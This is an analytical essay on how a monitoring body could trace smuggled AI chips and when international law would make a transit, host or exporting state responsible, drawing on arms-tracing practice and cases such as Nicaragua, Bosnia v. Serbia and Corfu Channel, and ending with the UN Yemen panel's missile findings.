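# From a Smuggled AI Chip to State Responsibility: What a Monitoring Body Would Have to Find

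## What can a chip trace prove, and what does it leave open?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The best known come from the US company Nvidia, whose recent generations are Hopper, which includes the H100, and Blackwell. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also lists Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. The United States restricts their export to China, but smugglers still take them there.

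Chips and the servers that hold them carry serial numbers. When one turns up where the rules do not allow it, an investigator can use the number to ask the maker who bought it, then follow the sales from buyer to buyer. This reconstruction of the item's chain of sale and custody is called a trace. A trace may well lead to a smuggler. Determining whether a government is responsible is harder, because the government may have ordered the smuggling, tolerated it, missed it or done everything reasonable to stop it, and the serial number does not show which. UN investigators and weapons inspectors have worked on this problem for decades with rifles, missile parts and nuclear equipment.

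### Why an AI agreement would follow the chips

Large AI models need thousands of chips because training, the stage in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, takes so much arithmetic. A training run of 10^27 operations would take a single H100 about 16,000 years at its rated speed of 1,979 trillion simple (8-bit) operations per second, a figure from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Two hundred thousand H100s would take about a month at that speed, and longer in practice, since no developer keeps every chip running at its rated speed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 200,000 chips as the minimum for a run of this size. Older runs were smaller. The same article estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased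 by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s for a Llama model in 2024.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI found that the largest AI data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and that the record has doubled every seven months. One smuggled server therefore has far too little computing capacity for a frontier training run. It matters mostly as evidence of a route that may have carried thousands more.

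Some researchers expect that governments may eventually want to limit large training runs, out of concern that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how states could check one another's compliance with such an agreement. They would have verifiers focus more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers, because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centers and developers will probably be able to split a run between distant sites. Data center operators would register their chips and where they are kept with a central regulator, and inspectors would check samples on site. The technical organization doing this work, the monitoring body, would sooner or later find a chip in one country that is registered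 in another. Scher and Thiergart focus on detecting violations and set enforcement aside.

### From the maker to the rack

A chip can change hands several times between the factory and the data center. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE mount the chips in complete machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how customers buy them. Some buy directly from Nvidia or from a server builder, while others buy from a reseller, which buys from a distributor. There are only a few major distributors, but there are many resellers, mostly small and spread around the world.

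Each transfer should leave records: a purchase order, an invoice, a bill of lading or air waybill, the carrier's tracking data, and a receipt from the destination warehouse. Near the maker, a handful of large companies that expect audits hold these records. Further down the chain, small firms in other jurisdictions hold them, and Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to follow a chip there unless the foreign government cooperates. Yet diversion tends to happen at that end of the chain, as it does with weapons. Inkstick reports that most of the factory-made weapons in illicit circulation across West Africa and the Sahel left their makers and exporters legally and were diverted later. A chip trace is therefore likely to be best documented for the early transfers, which nobody disputes.

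US export law assigns liability along the supply chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for chips that a reseller later diverts unless they knew about the plan, and ignoring warning signs does not protect them. The foreign reseller is also liable. But these rules apply to companies and individuals, so a breach does not establish whether any government is responsible.

A typical case involves up to three governments. The chip is lawfully sold from the exporting state, smugglers divert it through the transit state, and somebody installs it in the host state.

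### One trace, step by step

The method comes largely from arms control. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2014) describes weapons tracing as establishing an item's life cycle from manufacture to its latest known owners, to learn when, where and in what context it was diverted. Diversion here means moving an item to a user, place or use that nobody with the authority to do so had approved.

In an invented case, an inspector opens a rack in the host state on 20 September and copies a server's serial number. The maker uses the number to identify the distributor that bought the server in January. The distributor names a reseller in the transit state and supplies an air waybill. The carrier's tracking data match the waybill, and a warehouse receipt shows that the server was on the reseller's premises on 3 March. The reseller says it sold the server to a local cloud company in April and provides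 an invoice. The investigator visits the address on the invoice and finds an office that someone rented for four months. The company has dissolved, no carrier has a record of a delivery, and nobody can produce the company's books.

The investigator can now say with some confidence that the reseller is the last documented holder, that the server left the reseller between 3 March and 20 September, and that custody was lost at the reseller's warehouse or just after it. The cloud company is only the last alleged holder, and the allegation comes from a party with an obvious motive to invent a customer. Knowing where the chain of custody broke does not establish where the server went. It may have gone abroad straight from the warehouse, or it may have spent the summer in a real data center nearby.

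A real trace from November 2026 stopped at about the same place. The server builder Gigabyte matched serial numbers from machines reportedly in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but it did not know how the machines had reached China, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte says it shipped them under an export license, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). If so, the shipments to the Malaysian customer were permitted, and the important open question is how the machines then got to China.

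Many traces do not get even this far. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, sends makers, sellers and governments formal requests for an item's history. Its *A Case For Tracing* counts 3,087 such requests from 2015 to 2019 and 1,238 responses, a rate of 40 percent. In 30 percent of the traces the organization attempted, the records no longer existed or were inaccessible, sometimes because the company or state that held them had been dissolved.

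Part of that failure rate should not carry over to chips. Most of the weapons whose age the organization could establish were more than 20 years old, older than the period for which states promise to keep export records, while a smuggled AI chip is usually a year or two old. But with chips, people falsify the records from the start. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on press interviews with Chinese chip sellers, most of whom confirmed using overseas shell companies and simple tricks such as labeling shipments as tea or toys. Smugglers can also move a serial-number label from one machine to another, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming a chip's identity through the cryptographic key inside it. They rate document tracing as low in effectiveness and expect it to work only against actors of low to moderate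 sophistication. A state that runs its own procurement network is presumably more sophisticated than that, so document tracing is weakest against the actor whose involvement is hardest to establish.

With better records, the trace would break further down the chain. CNAS proposes that exporters notify the US government of every re-export and change of ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia already makes cloud providers in the region join a monitoring program before they can become official partners. In the invented case, measures like these might cut the window from six months to a few days, and might show that the cloud company never had the server.

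A chip trace would not show who paid, who knew or who gave permission. An invoice identifies the payer of record, but only bank records could show whose money it was. Proving knowledge requires messages, witnesses or a pattern of conduct. Permission is perhaps the hardest of the three to prove. If a customs officer in the transit state cleared the crate for export, the officer may have taken a bribe, followed a minister's instruction, or mistakenly believed that the crate contained ordinary goods.

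UN sanctions investigators work under the same limits. When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions such as an arms embargo, a committee of its members oversees them, and a small group of appointed investigators, called a panel of experts, reports violations to the committee. Panels depend on governments and companies to answer their questions. Small Arms Survey (2009) recounts that in 2003 the panel on Liberia found Serbian-made Zastava M70 rifles across the country, recorded some of the serial numbers and asked the Serbian defense ministry about them. Government troops and rebels were both carrying M70s, so a rifle's make alone could not show who had supplied whom. The panel needed the history of particular weapons, and such a trace soon stops if the countries of manufacture or import do not cooperate.

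### Four different claims

People who discuss a smuggled chip tend to confuse four claims: that it came from a certain place, that someone diverted it, that a state failed to prevent the diversion, and that a state took part in it. There can be overwhelming evidence for one claim and none for the next.

A trace is best at establishing a chip's origin. A maker's sales record, matched to a serial number that the inspector has reason to trust, is usually enough to prove it. Origin is also the least damaging claim, since a lawful sale to a lawful buyer does not count against the exporting state or the maker.

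To show diversion, an investigator needs both the trace and a rule, in force at the time, that the movement broke. An otherwise good case can fail because the timing is unclear. When Reuters found in April 2024 that Chinese entities had obtained restricted chips through local resellers, it could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the equipment before the United States tightened its controls the previous November, according to AsiaOne. A six-month gap between the last reliable record and the discovery is a real problem if the law changed during that time. Proof of diversion also reveals little about who ended up with the goods. Epoch AI estimates the scale of smuggling into China in two ways, one based on allegations that chips were diverted or went missing and the other on what is known of the resale market there. The two estimates overlap substantially, but neither method identifies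 who ended up using the chips.

A claim that a state failed to prevent the diversion depends mostly on what its officials knew or had reason to know, what controls they had, and whether they used them. A trace identifies the country where custody was lost, which tells the investigator whose controls to examine. A trace request can also matter, because it gives the authorities who receive it formal notice of a suspected diversion. If the reseller in the invented case ships another hundred servers that then disappear a year after the transit state received such a notice, that state is in a much worse position than it was the first time.

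Silence in reply to a request is weak evidence of complicity. Six in ten of the requests from Conflict Armament Research drew no response, and complicity is unlikely to explain all of them. But response rates vary a great deal between countries. Seven European states answered more than 95 percent of the time, and a refusal from a government with that record would deserve some attention.

The remaining claim is that a state took part, meaning that its officials or agencies ordered the chips, paid for them, moved them or covered for those who did. A trace sometimes turns up direct evidence of this, such as a ministry among the buyers or an official's signature on a false end-user certificate (the document that names the final recipient of exported goods). Even then, the signature may be forged, or the official may have sold it for private gain, and whether such a sale counts as an act of the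 state is a legal question called attribution. Finding the server in a government laboratory proves possession, but it doesn't show whether the laboratory commissioned the smuggling or bought from a dealer without asking where the stock came from.

How badly a state failed to prevent smuggling does not show whether it took part. A government with weak customs and no interest in AI can fail badly without taking part, while a government that runs a smuggling network may have excellent border controls and selectively let shipments through. One trace can also support different claims against different states. In the invented case, the exporting state has nothing to answer for so far. The transit state has to explain how a four-month-old company came to be the supposed buyer of a restricted server, and whether anyone checked. For the host state, the trace shows only where and when the inspector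 found the server running.

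## When is a state responsible for what private smugglers do?

Deciding whether the transit state in the invented case failed to stop a diversion or took part in one requires legal as well as factual analysis. A government can be closely involved in smuggling without being legally responsible for it, and it can be responsible for doing too little to stop smuggling in which it had no part.

The general rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of 59 articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly annexed the articles to a resolution in December 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts apply several of them as customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

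### Two conditions

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct, whether an act or a failure to act, is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations under international law. Attribution is necessary because a state can act only through people, who sign licenses, wave trucks through or forget to inspect warehouses. The law therefore needs rules about whose conduct counts as the state's.

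The articles are secondary rules, which set out when a breach of an obligation makes a state responsible and what follows. They do not list the obligations, which come from treaties and custom. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the annotated edition of the articles, calls these obligations primary rules.

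Many claims about smuggled chips would fail at this point today, because the restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are US law, and Article 2 requires a breach of an obligation that the transit or host state itself owes under international law. If a transit state has made no international commitment to stop re-exports, then even a shipment by its own officials, though attributable to the state, would probably not be a breach. The commitment must also bind the state at the time of the act (Article 13), so a treaty that took effect in June would not cover a shipment made that March.

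A state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of international law. Under Article 3, only international law determines whether a state's act is internationally wrongful. A host state whose laws let anyone buy any server would still breach a treaty that prohibited the purchase.

The test does not require bad intent or damage. The International Law Commission explains that only the act matters, unless the obligation itself mentions a state of mind. A state can also breach an obligation without causing damage. For example, if states agree to enact a uniform law and one of them doesn't, it has breached the agreement, and no other state has to show that it lost anything. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, confirmed in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a finding of responsibility does not depend on harm, although a state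 that wants compensation must prove that the wrongful act caused it harm. So a monitoring body would not have to show that anyone had trained a dangerous model, or any model, on the diverted chips.

The conduct of private people is not, as such, attributable to a state, even if the smuggler is a citizen or the shell company has an address in the capital. The International Law Commission reasons that states should answer for what they do as organizations, and that people who act on their own account are autonomous. Jurists advising the League of Nations took a similar view after assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania in 1923. They concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal.

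An investigator therefore has two possible grounds for finding a state responsible. The smuggling, or some part of it, may count as the state's own act, or the state may have breached a separate duty in how it dealt with the smugglers.

### Attribution, one figure at a time

Suppose the invented server had turned up in an army data center, and the army's purchasing office had bought it. An army is an organ of the state, and under Article 4 the conduct of any organ is the conduct of the state. Nobody has to prove that the president knew. The rule covers legislatures, ministries and courts at every level of government, so if a provincial government buys smuggled racks for a local technology park, that is the state's conduct just as a purchase by the defense ministry would be. The rule also applies to organs with separate legal personality. The International Law Commission notes that a state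 cannot escape its responsibilities "by a mere process of internal subdivision". This matters for chips because local governments often have their own reasons to want a data center, and a state could predictably argue that the capital knew nothing about it.

However, each act must be attributed to the state separately. The army's purchase is an act of the state, but the false invoices and mislabeled crates that brought the server to the army's supplier are still the work of private people. If an agreement prohibits governments from acquiring unregistered chips, the purchase is a breach and the investigator can largely ignore the smugglers. If it prohibits only unlicensed export, the purchase may not be a breach, and the investigator has to show that the army was also behind the shipment.

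A state-owned firm is a less certain case. Article 5 covers a person or entity that is not a state organ but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and only while it acts in that capacity, whoever owns it. When a state-owned telephone company buys servers for its cloud business, it acts as any private buyer would, so the purchase is not an act of the state under this article. But if the same company also runs the country's main free port, and a statute lets it inspect cargo and issue export clearances, it uses public power when it clears a crate of servers, so the clearance is an act of the state. The same would be true of a private port operator with those powers. An investigator would need the firm's statute and would have to know which function the firm was performing, and a trace contains neither.

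The law is strictest when smugglers bribe a customs officer. An officer who takes money to clear crates marked as tea, knowing that they contain servers, breaks his country's law and disobeys his instructions. Under Article 7 the clearance is still an act of the state, because he acted in his official capacity, using his stamp, his login and his power to let goods through. Lending the smugglers his own van on a day off would have been a private act. Without this rule, every government could plead that its officer had disobeyed orders, and foreigners who rely on an official stamp cannot check what those orders were. The rule may still seem hard on a government whose officer has betrayed it.

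The transit state may still not be in breach. If it promised not to authorize unlicensed exports, the corrupt clearance probably breaks that promise. If it promised only to make reasonable efforts against smuggling, one corrupt officer in an otherwise well-run and regularly audited service may not prove a breach. The officer's knowledge also may not count as the state's. The International Law Commission accepts that a breach may depend on what the "relevant" organs or agents knew, and a government could argue that a customs officer who hid the facts from his superiors is not one of them.

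The last case is a broker whom a ministry pays. He holds no office and has no public powers, so Articles 4, 5 and 7 do not ordinarily cover his conduct. Article 8 does if he is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and any one of these is enough. A message from the ministry ordering him to obtain 2,000 particular servers would be an instruction, so nobody would also have to show that officials supervised the job. If those servers were not lawfully available in the country, the ministry would find it hard to maintain that it never asked for smuggling. An order to find as many accelerators as possible, in a country where some are lawfully on sale, is much weaker evidence that it did. Payment alone is weaker still, since a ministry also pays a dealer when it buys from his stock.

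### How much control is enough?

A careful ministry will not put an order to smuggle in writing, so a case against the state will often depend on whether it controlled the smugglers. Two international courts have defined control differently.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had funded, armed and trained. The Court considered two ways of attributing the rebels' conduct to the United States. The first was to treat them as an organ of the US government, which requires what the Court later called "complete dependence", meaning that the group has no real autonomy from the state. The evidence did not show that. The second required the United States to have had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed the abuses. Heavy funding and supply did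 not amount to effective control, so the Court did not attribute the abuses to the United States. It did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct in arming and funding the contras, which breached its duty not to intervene in Nicaragua.

In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the appeals judges of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on the relationship between Yugoslavia and the Bosnian Serb army. They found that Yugoslavia had "overall control" of that army, and held that this was also enough to make the state responsible for what the army did, without proof that Belgrade had ordered or directed any particular operation. Providing money and equipment did not amount to overall control unless the state also helped plan or coordinate the group's general activity. For individuals and unorganized groups,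 the judges kept a stricter rule that required specific instructions from the state.

The choice between overall control and effective control could decide a chip case. Suppose a ministry in the host state finances a trading company, gives it a target of 5,000 accelerators a year and reviews its results every quarter. The company picks the resellers, the routes and the false papers. If the test is overall control, and if that test extends to commercial networks, the smuggling probably counts as the state's act. If the test is effective control, the investigator has to connect officials to the particular shipments that broke the rules. The choice matters less with a lone broker, because both tests then require something close to instructions.

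The Court had to choose in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica, and the Court agreed that this was genocide. Yugoslavia, whose legal position Serbia had inherited, had given the Bosnian Serbs large political, military and financial support, and had paid the salaries of some of their officers. It had also handled the promotion of their commander, Ratko Mladić, although Serbia described this as an administrative confirmation of a Bosnian Serb decision.

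None of this made the officers organs of Yugoslavia. The Bosnian Serb leadership had appointed them to their commands and, as far as the evidence showed, gave them their orders. The Bosnian Serb army was not completely dependent on Belgrade either. The two had disagreed about strategy, which the Court took as a sign of limited but real independence. The remaining basis for attribution was Article 8, under which the Court rejected the overall control test and applied the test from *Nicaragua*.

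The Court rejected the overall control test for several reasons. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals and had not needed to rule on state responsibility to decide its case. The degree of state involvement that makes a war international can also differ from the degree that makes a state responsible for a specific act in that war, so the two questions need not share a test. Most importantly, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretched the link between conduct and responsibility "almost to breaking point". The Court also rejected Bosnia's argument that, because genocide consists of many acts over a long time, it should look at control over the whole campaign. It held that the rules of attribution are the same for every wrong unless a special rule clearly provides otherwise, and that an applicant must show instructions or effective control for each operation.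 Bosnia could not show either, because the evidence indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

A fair objection to the effective control test is that it lets a government avoid responsibility by not asking questions. The government can fund a network and set its targets, and it isn't responsible for the network's crimes as long as it leaves the details to others. But a looser test also has a real drawback, since states fund a great many organizations, and some of those will break the law for reasons of their own. For a chip agreement, it is safer to assume that effective control applies. The Court considered the looser test of overall control at length and rejected it, and a government facing a finding based on that test would immediately cite the rejection. States that prefer another test can write one into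 their agreement, because under Article 55 special rules displace the general ones.

Each of these tests requires a known actor. The International Law Commission quotes an arbitral tribunal for claims between Iran and the United States, which said that a claimant must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". In the invented trace, nobody knows who moved the server after it left the reseller's warehouse, so the investigator cannot yet prove or disprove that the actor was associated with a state.

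A state can also become responsible for private conduct after the fact. Under Article 11, this happens when the state "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. The classic example is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. In the Court's view, the militants were not acting for Iran when they stormed the embassy, but the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leader endorsed it and decided to continue it. A host government that discovers a smuggled cluster in a private data center and keeps quiet has not adopted the smuggling. A minister's praise for the owner probably would not amount to adoption either. It would be different if the government took over the cluster, announced that the country had been right to get the chips this way, and kept the supply route running. Even then, the state would be responsible only for as much of the conduct as it had adopted through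 its words or actions.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court treated Articles 4 and 8 as customary law and declined to decide whether the other attribution articles were. Anyone who expects to rely on Article 5 or 11 against a government therefore has reason to want that article's wording repeated in the agreement.

### What the state knew, and what it did about it

Most smugglers are probably not agents of any state in the sense of Article 8. The question is then whether the government met its duty of due diligence, which is to use the means reasonably open to it to prevent harm or violations by others. If it did not, the state is responsible for its own omission, while the smuggler's conduct remains private. The International Law Commission remarks that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as claims based on acts.

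In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the Court held Albania responsible for mine explosions in its waters without establishing who had laid the mines. Two British warships had struck them in 1946, and dozens of sailors died. The Court found Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that the mines were there and did nothing to warn approaching ships. A government that knows about a smuggling ring and leaves it alone could be responsible in the same way, even if nobody finds out who the ring was working for.

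The Court also held that control over territory does not by itself prove that a state knew, or should have known, of everything unlawful that people did there. Finding a smuggled server in the host state is therefore a reason to ask whether the state knew or should have known of it, but not proof that it did. The Court described a duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. An American export rule does not obviously give the United States a right against a country through which chips pass, but an agreement between the two countries would.

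*Bosnia v. Serbia* depended mostly on what counts as knowing and doing enough. Bosnia failed to attribute the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia, but it could still rely on the Genocide Convention, in which states undertake to prevent genocide as well as not to commit it. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) report in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* that Serbia was not liable for committing genocide but had violated the Convention by failing to prevent the genocide of over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims.

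The Court first examined Serbia's means. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and these vary greatly with its distance from the events, the strength of its political and other ties to the perpetrators, and what international law allows it to do. No other party to the Convention had as much influence over the Bosnian Serbs as Yugoslavia did. Its ties to them were too loose for the Court to attribute their acts to it, but strong enough to show that it could have tried to stop them.

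The Court also considered what Yugoslavia knew. A state's duty to act arises when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, even if the harm is not certain. On 14 July 1995, while the killings were going on, the European Union's negotiator expressed serious concern to the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, the most powerful figure on the Yugoslav side, and pressed for access to the people of Srebrenica. Two years earlier the Court had ordered Yugoslavia to ensure that groups under its "control, direction or influence" did not commit genocide. Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger. The Court held that it should have made its best efforts to prevent genocide, and Belgrade did not show that it had taken any steps to do so.

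Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that Mladić would have gone ahead regardless. The Court called that irrelevant, partly because it is hard to prove and partly because several states acting together might succeed where one would fail. The same reasoning would defeat a government's argument that smugglers always find another route. Suppose again that the reseller ships another hundred servers after the transit state has received a trace request. If an agreement obliges that state to prevent diversion, and it could have suspended the reseller's trading license with a single letter but did nothing, it has probably breached the agreement. That is so even if the smugglers would have found a new reseller within a week.

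In 2007 the Court left unclear how far this reasoning extends beyond genocide. It said it was interpreting one convention, not laying down a general rule about duties to prevent. Later courts have used the same ideas in quite different fields.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, gave the fullest description of diligence. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies with the rules. Nauru, which was sponsoring such a company, wanted to know how much it could lose. The American Society of International Law's *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber* puts Nauru's population at less than 10,000 and its GDP at $34 million, so liability for one bad accident might have been more than the country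 could pay.

Under *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a state with a "responsibility to ensure" that a company it sponsors complies must use adequate means and do its utmost, but it does not have to guarantee compliance every time. The Chamber explained that treaties use the word "ensure" where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for each violation by people under its jurisdiction, but equally unsatisfactory to treat private conduct as none of its concern. That description fits a government with a hundred data centers and a dozen hardware resellers on its territory.

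To do its utmost, the sponsoring state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance, and it must enforce them with some vigilance, which includes monitoring what operators do. ASIL adds that the measures must stay in force for as long as the mining contract does, and that a private contract between the state and the company cannot replace them. The state also fails in its diligence if it ignores plausible indications of a risk, even if the scientific evidence is incomplete.

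According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the standard can rise as knowledge and technology improve, and it is stricter for riskier activities, so extracting minerals calls for more care than looking for them. For chips, this suggests that a state should watch a reseller that handles thousands of accelerators more closely than one that handles a few workstations. It also suggests that a state that relies on paper invoices today may fall short in a few years if reliable ways of checking a chip's location become cheap and common.

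If the standard depends on a state's means, then a small, poor transit state with few customs officers owes less than a rich one, and smugglers have a reason to go there. The Chamber saw the same danger in mining at sea, where companies might register with "sponsoring states of convenience", and it held that developing states have the same general duties as developed ones. Yet the precautionary rule it applied refers to each state's capabilities, as does the International Court of Justice's due diligence test in the climate opinion. The two positions are partly compatible. Every state can be required to have a law against diversion and an office that answers trace requests, since these are cheap, while the number of warehouses its inspectors must visit can vary with its budget. But a government that spends freely to attract data centers has a weak case for claiming that it can't afford to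 inspect any of them.

In its climate opinion of July 2025, the Court applied the definition of diligence from *Bosnia v. Serbia* to the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, despite its earlier caution about generalizing from the duty to prevent genocide. It said the duty includes adopting appropriate measures that take account of scientific and technological information and of international standards, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states. It called the standard for climate change stringent because the risk is well established and affects everyone.

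The most useful part for chips concerns private companies. The International Court of Justice said that states have a duty to regulate private actors, and that a state's failure to do so is attributable to that state. Some states had argued that the emissions of private companies are not attributable to governments, but under the Court's reasoning they don't have to be. A monitoring body could reason in the same way about a government that never required data centers to register their hardware. It would not need to identify the smugglers or show that the government had any connection with them.

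The advisory opinion makes it harder for a government that has accepted a duty to control AI chips to defend itself by pointing out that the smugglers were private citizens. It cannot create that duty where no treaty or custom has done so. The opinion is about greenhouse gases, and advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments bind the parties to a case.

### When a diverted chip proves a breach, and when it does not

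Due diligence is an obligation of conduct. The state promises to try to prevent smuggling, so a smuggled chip does not by itself show a breach. A transit state might license its resellers, inspect their warehouses twice a year, answer every trace request within a week and prosecute the offenders it catches. If smugglers then bribe a driver and take a pallet of servers out of the country, the state has probably still met its duty, even though the harm is the same as if it had done nothing. To find a breach, an investigator needs to identify something the state could reasonably have done and didn't.

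The missing chip is still relevant, because under Article 14 a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court accepted that a state which negligently ignores a risk therefore does not breach such a duty if the event never happens. So where an agreement obliges a state to prevent diversion, diversion is necessary for a breach but not sufficient. By contrast, a state can breach a duty to pass an export law or to inspect warehouses even if no chip is diverted.

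A state breaches an obligation of result when the required outcome does not occur, however hard it tried. If an agreement stated that no unregistered accelerator may operate on a party's territory, the server the inspector found on 20 September would be enough for a finding against the host state, provided that it was unregistered and running. The inspector would not need to ask who smuggled it in, what the government knew, or whether the customs service was effective. The breach would last as long as the server kept running.

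Such a rule would appeal to a monitoring body because the body could apply it using evidence it would actually have, such as a serial number and a photograph of a rack. Evidence of what ministers knew is rare. But the finding would establish only that the host state had not delivered what it promised, and would leave open whether the government was complicit, careless or unlucky. Governments that take their promises seriously might refuse to agree to the rule, because it would put them in breach whenever a criminal hid a server on their territory.

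A state would have few defenses. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. A state that joined an agreement written to stop smuggling could hardly call smuggling unforeseen. Article 23 also does not excuse a state that accepted the risk of the situation, and a court might well find that a state accepted that risk by promising unconditionally that no unregistered chip would operate.

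After the seabed opinion, a court would probably read a clause saying that each party "shall ensure" that no diversion takes place as a promise to make best efforts, even if the drafter meant it as a guarantee. To create an obligation of result, the drafter has to describe the outcome itself and make clear that the state is responsible if it is not achieved.

One agreement can also contain both kinds of duty. The International Court of Justice observed in its climate opinion that the distinction between them is not strict, and that neither is automatically more demanding. Under the seabed rules, for example, sponsoring states have a general duty to ensure compliance as well as direct obligations, such as assisting the international authority that supervises the mining. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated compliance with these direct obligations as relevant to whether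 a state had been diligent. For chips, the equivalent obligations might be to keep a register, answer trace requests by a deadline and admit inspectors. A government largely controls whether it does these things, so it's reasonable to require them without exception. A state that never answers a trace request would breach its duty to answer, and its failure to answer would also count against it in judging whether it had tried to prevent diversion.

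The duty to prevent smuggling and the duty to punish it are also separate. A transit state may have done nothing wrong before the servers left, because it had no way of knowing about the first shipment. It can still breach a duty to prosecute the smugglers if it later learns their names and lets them keep trading.

### Helping another state

The rules discussed so far make a state responsible for its own agents or its own lack of care. Under Article 16, a state is also responsible if it aids or assists another state in an internationally wrongful act, knows the circumstances of that act, and would itself have acted wrongfully by doing the same thing.

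Suppose the host state's army is buying servers in breach of an agreement, and the transit state's trade ministry, knowing this, issues false end-user certificates for the shipments. The ministry has helped another state commit a wrongful act, and if both states are parties to the agreement, both are responsible. Other states can then hold either one to account under Article 47.

Article 16 applies only if all its conditions are met. If the buyer is a private cloud company, the host state may have committed no wrongful act for another state to assist. Article 16 then doesn't apply, though the false certificates may well breach some other duty. If the transit state never joined the agreement, buying the servers would not have been wrongful for it, so under the text of the article it can help without being responsible. If few states join the agreement, smugglers and the governments behind them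 would therefore have a choice of countries that can legally ignore the smuggling.

The knowledge requirement is demanding, as *Bosnia v. Serbia* shows. Bosnia argued that Serbia had been complicit in the genocide, and the Court used Article 16 as a guide, although the Bosnian Serb entity was not a state. There was little doubt that the killers had relied in part on resources from Belgrade. But they had decided on the killings only shortly before carrying them out between about 13 and 16 July, and the evidence did not establish that Belgrade was still supplying them when it knew that genocide was coming or under way. The complicity claim therefore failed. Bosnia's claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide succeeded because it was enough for that claim that Belgrade should have been aware of a serious danger of genocide.

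In the Court's view, complicity also requires a positive act, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing. A transit government that merely neglects its ports therefore faces only a claim that it failed to exercise diligence. If its officials learn that a foreign army is the real customer and keep approving the paperwork, the transit government may also be responsible for assisting that army's government.

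## How did the UN panel on Yemen get from missile parts to a finding against Iran?

On the evening of 4 November 2017, pieces of a ballistic missile fell inside the perimeter of Riyadh's international airport. The Houthis, an armed movement that had seized control of Yemen's government in January 2015, had launched it from northern Yemen, roughly 1,000 kilometers away. None of the missiles in Yemen's prewar stockpile could fly that far. The Houthis were at war with a Saudi-led coalition and had been under a UN arms embargo since 14 April 2015.

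The embargo, in paragraph 14 of Security Council resolution 2216, requires every state to take the necessary measures to keep arms from reaching the people the Council has listed and those acting for them, whether the arms come as a sale or a gift, and directly or through others. The duty covers arms that leave a state's territory, pass through it or come from its nationals. A state can therefore breach paragraph 14 without supplying any arms itself.

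The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2018) found Iran in non-compliance with paragraph 14 because it "failed to take the necessary measures" to keep missile technology from the Houthis. The panel also wrote that it had no evidence of who the supplier was. A monitoring body that had found a smuggled server, but not the smuggler, would be tempted to argue the same way.

### What the debris showed

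Saudi authorities, who were not neutral, had recovered most of the debris and stored it at two military bases. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen spent 17 to 21 November in Saudi Arabia examining the remains of missiles from four attacks that year. It also visited four places where parts of the 4 November missile had landed, which let it confirm the flight path the Saudis had given. It could not confirm the flight paths of the other missiles, and it could fully inspect only the 4 November missile. The panel still judged the evidence for itself, and concluded that the missile fired at the Saudi city of Ta'if on 26 July was probably just a lightened Scud, an old Soviet type that Yemen's army had owned for years.

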